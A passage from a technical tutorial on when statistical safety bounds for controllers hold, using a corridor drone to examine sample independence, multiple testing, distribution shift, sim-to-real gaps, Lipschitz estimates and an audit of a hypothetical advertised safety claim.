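The binomial equation gives an ε for any N and k, even if the runs were not independent or the simulator does not resemble the machine. Robust value iteration likewise gives a bound even if the finite model has the wrong noise. The engineer therefore has to check the assumptions separately.

### Independent samples

Binomial, scenario, compression and PAC-Bayes bounds all need independent samples, and so do transition intervals estimated from data. Suppose ten two-minute flights end without a crash. Each flight is one sample of whether a flight crashes, so N = 10, and at β = 10⁻⁶ this gives ε = 75%. Counting the 12,000 time steps in those flights as samples would give ε = 0.12%, but that bound would be invalid because steps from the same flight are not independent.

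Successive states of one run are not even exchangeable (equally likely in any order), as *Single Trajectory Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out. A long run can still support a claim about single steps, such as how often the drone comes within a metre of the wall. The standard technique, described in *Nearly Instance-Optimal Parameter Recovery from Many Trajectories via Hellinger Localization* (2025), uses one data point per mixing time, which is roughly how long it takes for the state to become nearly independent of its earlier value. If this takes ten seconds, the ten flights supply 120 usable points. If the drone is not near the wall at any of them, ε is 11%, and the engineer must add a term to β for the remaining dependence between the points. According to *Uniform error bounds for quantized dynamical models* (2026), the resulting bounds hold for any learning algorithm, which compensates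 for the smaller effective sample.

Knowing the form of the equations can make independent runs unnecessary. Samari and colleagues describe methods for linear systems that need only one recorded run, if the inputs vary enough. Without noise, as few as n + m steps can be enough to determine the equations of a system with n state variables and m inputs. Three steps can be enough for the drone without gusts or a speed limiter.

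Separate runs can also depend on each other. If a team flies 50 times on each of 20 afternoons without a crash, treating the 1,000 flights as independent gives ε = 1.4%. But flights on the same afternoon share the weather. For a claim about a flight on a new afternoon, the safe count is 20, which gives ε = 50%. Failures that cluster by day, operator or machine are a sign of this problem. In a simulator, the usual cause is a repeated random seed, which produces identical trajectories.

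### Selection and repeated testing

The binomial bound also requires the engineer to fix the policy before the test. Suppose 100 policies each crash on 0.5% of flights, and the engineer tests all of them on 1,000 flights. Each policy has a 0.7% chance of completing the test without a crash. If the policies tend to crash on different flights, the chance that at least one completes it without a crash is about 49%. For such a policy, the engineer would report ε = 0.46% at β = 0.01, which is below its true crash probability of 0.5%.

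Dividing β by 100 corrects for the choice. In this example, the bound for a policy with no crashes rises from 0.46% to 0.92%. At β = 10⁻⁶ and 10,000 flights, it rises from 0.14% to 0.18%. The divisor must be the number of policies that the engineer could have chosen, including discarded network sizes and earlier versions saved during training. Alternatively, the engineer can use one batch of flights to choose a policy and a fresh batch to test it, without dividing β. A much higher crash rate on the fresh batch suggests that the first result was partly luck.

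Retraining after a failed test is harder to correct for, because the next policy may depend on the test flights. If the engineer learns only that the policy failed, and fixed the retraining procedure in advance, dividing β by the maximum number of attempts keeps the bound valid, even when every attempt is tested on the same flights. If the engineer looks at the crashes and trains on them, the next test needs fresh flights or a bound designed for training data, such as the one for Pick-to-Learn.

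An engineer who keeps testing until a policy passes still needs to correct for the repeated attempts, even if each test uses fresh flights. One option is to test attempt j at β/(j(j+1)), because these values add up to at most β however many attempts there are. At β = 10⁻⁶, the tenth attempt then needs about a third more flights than a single test at β would.

*Online Complexity Estimation for Repetitive Scenario Design* proposes using the violation probabilities of earlier designs to learn the right sample size when an engineer repeatedly redesigns a policy under slowly changing conditions. Measuring those probabilities by sampling takes extra data, which the paper's analysis does not count. The convergence proof also covers only fixed conditions.

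### The same distribution in deployment

Every sampled bound refers to the distribution that the samples came from. The total variation distance τ between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. A crash is an event, so if the test supports a bound of ε, the crash probability in deployment is at most

ε + τ.

For ε = 0.001 and τ = 0.05, the bound is 0.051, which is 51 times the tested value of 0.001. More test flights cannot bring the bound below 0.05.

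*From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics* (2024) defines τ equivalently as the share of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other. The bound is nearly exact when all of that share moves to cases that crash. In the fleet where 2% of launches began at full speed half a metre from the wall, a new flight crashed with probability 2.1%. If the share of such launches rises to 5%, τ is 0.03 and the crash probability rises to 5.1%. The same paper shows that a claim about average cost is more fragile, because if the cost of a failure has no upper limit, the average cost can be infinite for any positive τ.

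Comparing deployment logs with the test conditions can reveal a shift. If 5% of launches come from a place that the test never sampled, a log of 90 launches has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. If the share is 0.1%, the log needs about 4,600 launches for the same chance.

A correction can be less pessimistic when the engineer knows what has changed. The survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes weighting the calibration data when the distribution of inputs changes but the outcome for each input stays the same. For the fleet, the engineer can test the two kinds of launch separately and average the two bounds, weighting each by that kind's share of the new launches.

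*Adversarially and Distributionally Robust Virtual Energy Storage Systems via the Scenario Approach* (2025) notes that provable guarantees are extremely difficult to obtain without some known link between the old and new distributions. The paper measures the difference between them by the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to move. If every launch moves from exactly 0 m to exactly 0.01 m, τ is 1, but the Wasserstein distance is only 0.01 m.

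To use that distance, the engineer must know how much a change in the starting position can affect a flight. Suppose that moving the start brings the drone closer to the wall by at most the distance moved. The engineer then counts every test flight that comes within 0.5 m of the wall as a failure. A new flight can crash only if its counterpart in the test distribution would have counted as a failure or if its start has moved by at least 0.5 m. With an average shift of 0.01 m, the second case has probability at most 0.01/0.5, or 2%, so the bound is ε + 0.02.

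### Errors that accumulate over a run

A simulator that is almost right at each step can be badly wrong about a whole flight. If the distribution of its next state differs from the real one by a total variation distance of at most η at every state that the final policy visits, the distributions of T-step runs differ by at most

1 − (1−η)^T ≤ Tη.

For η = 0.0001 and the drone's 1,200 steps, this is 11.3%, so a bound of 0.1% in simulation becomes a bound of 11.4% for the real drone. To keep it at or below 5%, η must be no more than about 0.00004.

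Adding the errors this way can be too pessimistic. Suppose the gusts are Gaussian and independent, and the simulator's average gust is off by 1% of the standard deviation. Each step then has η = 0.004, and the formula gives a bound on τ of 99% for the whole flight. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two gust sequences is 1,200 × 0.00005 = 0.06. Pinsker's inequality, which limits τ to the square root of half the divergence, gives a bound of 17%, close to the exact distance of 14%.

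### Measuring the gap between simulator and machine

Total variation is a poor measure of the difference between a machine and its model when both are nearly deterministic, because a one-millimetre difference between their states can make it 1, its maximum. Most methods therefore measure the distance between the two systems' states and add it to the safety margin.

In *A New Simulation Metric to Determine Safe Environments and Controllers* (Ghosh, Bansal and colleagues, 2019), the engineer enlarges every obstacle by the measured distance between the real and modelled trajectories. The standard measure takes the worst distance over all controllers, which can enlarge the obstacles so much that no safe route remains. Ghosh and colleagues count only cases where the controller is safe in the model but the real system breaks the specification. A scenario program estimates this distance from runs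 of the real system, so the result has its own ε and β. The case studies used simulators of a quadrotor and a car, not hardware.

In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) measure the gap between a model and the physical robot. They draw N pairs of a state and an input, run the robot briefly from each, and record the largest difference Λ from the model's prediction. With confidence 1 − (1−ε)^N, the probability that the difference for a new pair exceeds Λ is at most ε. For ε = 1%, 99% confidence requires 459 pairs. They then add random disturbances of size up to Λ to the model and test the controller in simulation. The resulting controllers steered small wheeled robots and a four-legged robot around obstacles without further tuning.

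The pairs must be independent draws from a fixed distribution, but the states along a controlled run generally are not. The random disturbances can also fail to account for a systematic error. Suppose Λ is 1 cm and the robot takes 100 steps. Uniform random errors along one axis typically add up to a drift of about 6 cm, while an error of 1 cm in the same direction at every step adds up to 1 m. Planning for the worst disturbance of size Λ at each step would cover this case.

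A newer method, presented in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026), lets the gap depend on the state and input. The paper compares a simple model of a wheeled robot with a detailed simulator that includes noise. An earlier controller, whose gap function ignored the noise, collided in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs from one starting point. The new controller did not collide in 1,000 runs.

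The stated 95.95% guarantee is weaker than this result suggests. It covers the average trajectory, which can avoid an obstacle even if some runs hit it. The proof also applies Chebyshev's inequality to one state and input at a time, while a controller needs the gap to be correct at all of them at once. The gap is between a model and a simulator, so the guarantee applies to a real robot only if the simulator is accurate. Sangeerth and colleagues plan to measure the gap on real data.

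Statistical methods can correct a simulator's bias without modelling its cause. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run n trials both on a robot and in simulation, plus many more in simulation alone. Their basic estimate of the robot's average score is

average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) over the n pairs.

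The second term corrects the bias. With 60 pairs and 700 extra simulations of a robot arm that picks up objects, the width of the 90% confidence interval fell from 0.187 to 0.16. The method saved 20% to 25% of the hardware trials when the real and simulated scores had a correlation of about 0.6 to 0.7, but none when the correlation was −0.05.

The real and simulated test cases must come from the same distribution. Badithela and colleagues could only approximate this, because they had about 120 real objects and took the additional simulated objects from a separate collection. An interval of width 0.16 is also far too wide to establish a crash probability of 0.1%.

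If the simulator is right except for a few unknown parameters, such as mass or friction, the engineer can estimate those parameters on the real machine. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) then bounds the policy's average safety cost by the limit it met in training plus a Lipschitz constant times the expected estimation error. This bound assumes that the policy met the limit in training for every parameter value, including the real one.

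### The state and the noise in a finite model

A finite model assumes that the policy observes the state and that the next state depends only on the current state, the input and fresh noise (the Markov property). If the drone's motors respond two steps late, its next velocity also depends on an earlier command. Position and velocity are then an incomplete state, and adding the last two commands increases the number of variables from two to four. A noisy position sensor causes a similar problem because the policy reacts to the estimated position, not the true one.

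A model that assumes independent noise at each step can greatly underestimate the probability of a violation if the noise actually persists from one step to the next. Suppose each gust accelerates the drone by 0.2 m/s² forwards or backwards with equal probability, and neither the policy nor the speed limiter counteracts it. With an independent gust at every step, the speed changes by 0.6 m/s or more over 100 steps with probability 0.35%. If each gust lasts ten steps, that probability is 34%.

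The engineer can detect these problems by subtracting the model's predictions from a recorded flight and testing whether the errors correlate with earlier errors or commands. Adding the current gust to the state fixes the second model but gives the state another dimension. Tests on whole runs don't need either assumption, as long as the runs include the real delays, sensors and gust sequences.

### Lipschitz constants estimated from data

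Methods that use a Lipschitz constant need a true upper limit on a function's slope. The largest slope in the data is never above the true maximum and may be far below it. Suppose a function has slope 1 along the 100 m corridor, except for a 1 cm strip where the slope is 100. If the engineer measures the slope at 1,000 random places, there is a 90% probability that all of them miss the strip and every measurement equals 1.

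Extreme value theory offers an estimate above the largest observed slope. The engineer takes the largest slope in each of many batches, fits a reverse Weibull distribution to these maxima, and uses the upper end of that distribution as the estimate. *Planning with Learned Dynamics* (2020) adds a margin so that the estimate exceeds the true constant with a chosen probability. This relies on the fitted distribution being correct, and in the corridor example the batches would contain no unusual slopes to fit.

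*Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) notes that earlier estimation methods did not certify the quality of their estimates, and gives conditions under which its own estimate is valid with high probability. *Data-Driven Incremental GAS Certificate of Nonlinear Homogeneous Networks* (2025) notes that the extreme-value estimate is guaranteed to reach the true constant only in the limit of infinite data, so an estimate from a finite dataset needs a confidence level. The engineer has to add the probability that the estimate is wrong to β. If the estimate is right with probability 99%, the whole claim is limited to 99% confidence, even if the scenario program used β = 10⁻⁶.

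A limit derived from known equations or network weights avoids this loss. But Salamati and colleagues observe that the function may also depend on the certificate. Their constant depends on the certificate's coefficients, and computing those coefficients requires the constant. Capping the coefficients in advance removes this circular dependence.

### The specification and the real hazard

Whichever method is used, the bound covers only the failures included in the specification. A bound on touching the wall does not cover hitting a person, running out of battery or dropping the cargo. Checking only at each time step can also miss a collision. At 1 m/s, the drone moves 0.1 m between checks, so it could pass through a cable 2 cm thick between two of them. If it flies in a straight line between checks, enlarging each obstacle by 5 cm in every direction is enough to catch these collisions. Hazards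 missing from the specification are harder to find, and the best evidence of them comes from incident reports and near misses that counted as safe under the specification.

### People and agents who react

When pedestrians or other drivers react to a policy, data collected under that policy come from a different distribution than the next policy will face. Binny (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, calls this an "endogenous distribution shift", recalibrates repeatedly to address it, and gives conditions under which the process converges.

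Recalibration alone can fail before it converges. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) simulates a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it. The planner predicts the pedestrian's path and draws a safety radius around the predicted path that should contain the true path in 90% of runs. After each batch of 1,000 runs, it computes a new radius and a new plan. When the planner used each new radius without a correction, the share of true paths inside the radius fell to nearly zero in the early rounds.

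Their correction increases the radius by the largest change in the pedestrian's path that the new plan could cause. This change is calculated as a sensitivity constant times the largest change in the car's inputs. With the correction, at least 90% of the paths stayed inside the radius. The sensitivity constant is again a Lipschitz constant, so an estimate that is too low invalidates the guarantee.

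In a second test, a quadcopter flew among five others. When new data show that a smaller radius q would have been enough, the rule changes the radius from r to (q + κr)/(1 + κ), where κ measures how strongly a change in the radius feeds back into the other agents' behaviour. With r = 8 m, q = 1.31 m and κ = 0.6, the next radius was 3.82 m, and it later settled near 1 m. The convergence theorem requires κ below 1/3, so it does not cover this test. None of the compared methods had a collision, because the other quadcopters had themselves learned to avoid collisions.

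*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies a similar sensitivity correction to teams of agents that share the calculation. According to the paper, some other corrections guarantee coverage only on average or only in the long run.

The assumption fails completely when an adversary can choose the conditions. In the fleet with a 2.1% crash probability, an attacker who can choose the launch position can make every flight crash. Even if only one gust sequence in a million causes a crash, someone with a copy of the policy and control over the airflow can search for one that does. The engineer then needs a worst-case bound over everything the attacker can choose, with probabilities only for the remaining noise. In a finite model, the engineer can add the attacker's options to the adversary's choices in robust value iteration.

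### Auditing an invented claim

Suppose a company advertises the corridor drone as "99.9% safe with 99.9999% confidence". Its evidence is 13,809 simulated flights without a crash, the number the binomial bound requires for ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻⁶. An auditor first asks what the claim covers.

- "Safe" means that the drone did not touch the wall within 1,200 steps. It does not cover people in the corridor, or flights longer than two minutes.
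- "99.9%" is an average over simulated launches and gusts. The crash probability from one particular launch pad could be much higher.
- "99.9999%" refers to the random draw of the simulated flights. It does not include any doubt about the simulator.
- The drone is a particular network, and the company has to show that it has not retrained the network since the test.

The auditor then checks the evidence and recalculates the bound on the crash probability after each finding.

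| Finding | Bound |
|---|---|
| The claim as stated | 0.10% |
| 2,809 flights repeat earlier random seeds, which leaves 11,000 | 0.13% |
| The network was the best of 20 on these flights, so β is divided by 20 | 0.15% |
| Launch logs show a shift of up to τ = 0.01 between pads | 1.15% |
| The simulator may be wrong by up to η = 0.00001 per step | 2.35% |

The limit on τ comes from a finite number of logged launches and holds with 99% confidence, so the whole claim now holds with just under 99% confidence. The value of η is assumed, because nobody has measured the simulator that precisely. The simulated gusts also do not react to the drone, so the claim applies only while no other aircraft or people share the corridor.

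A bound of 2.35% at 99% confidence would take only 194 real flights without a crash. If the company makes each flight's launch and weather an independent draw from the conditions of actual use, this smaller test needs neither τ nor η.
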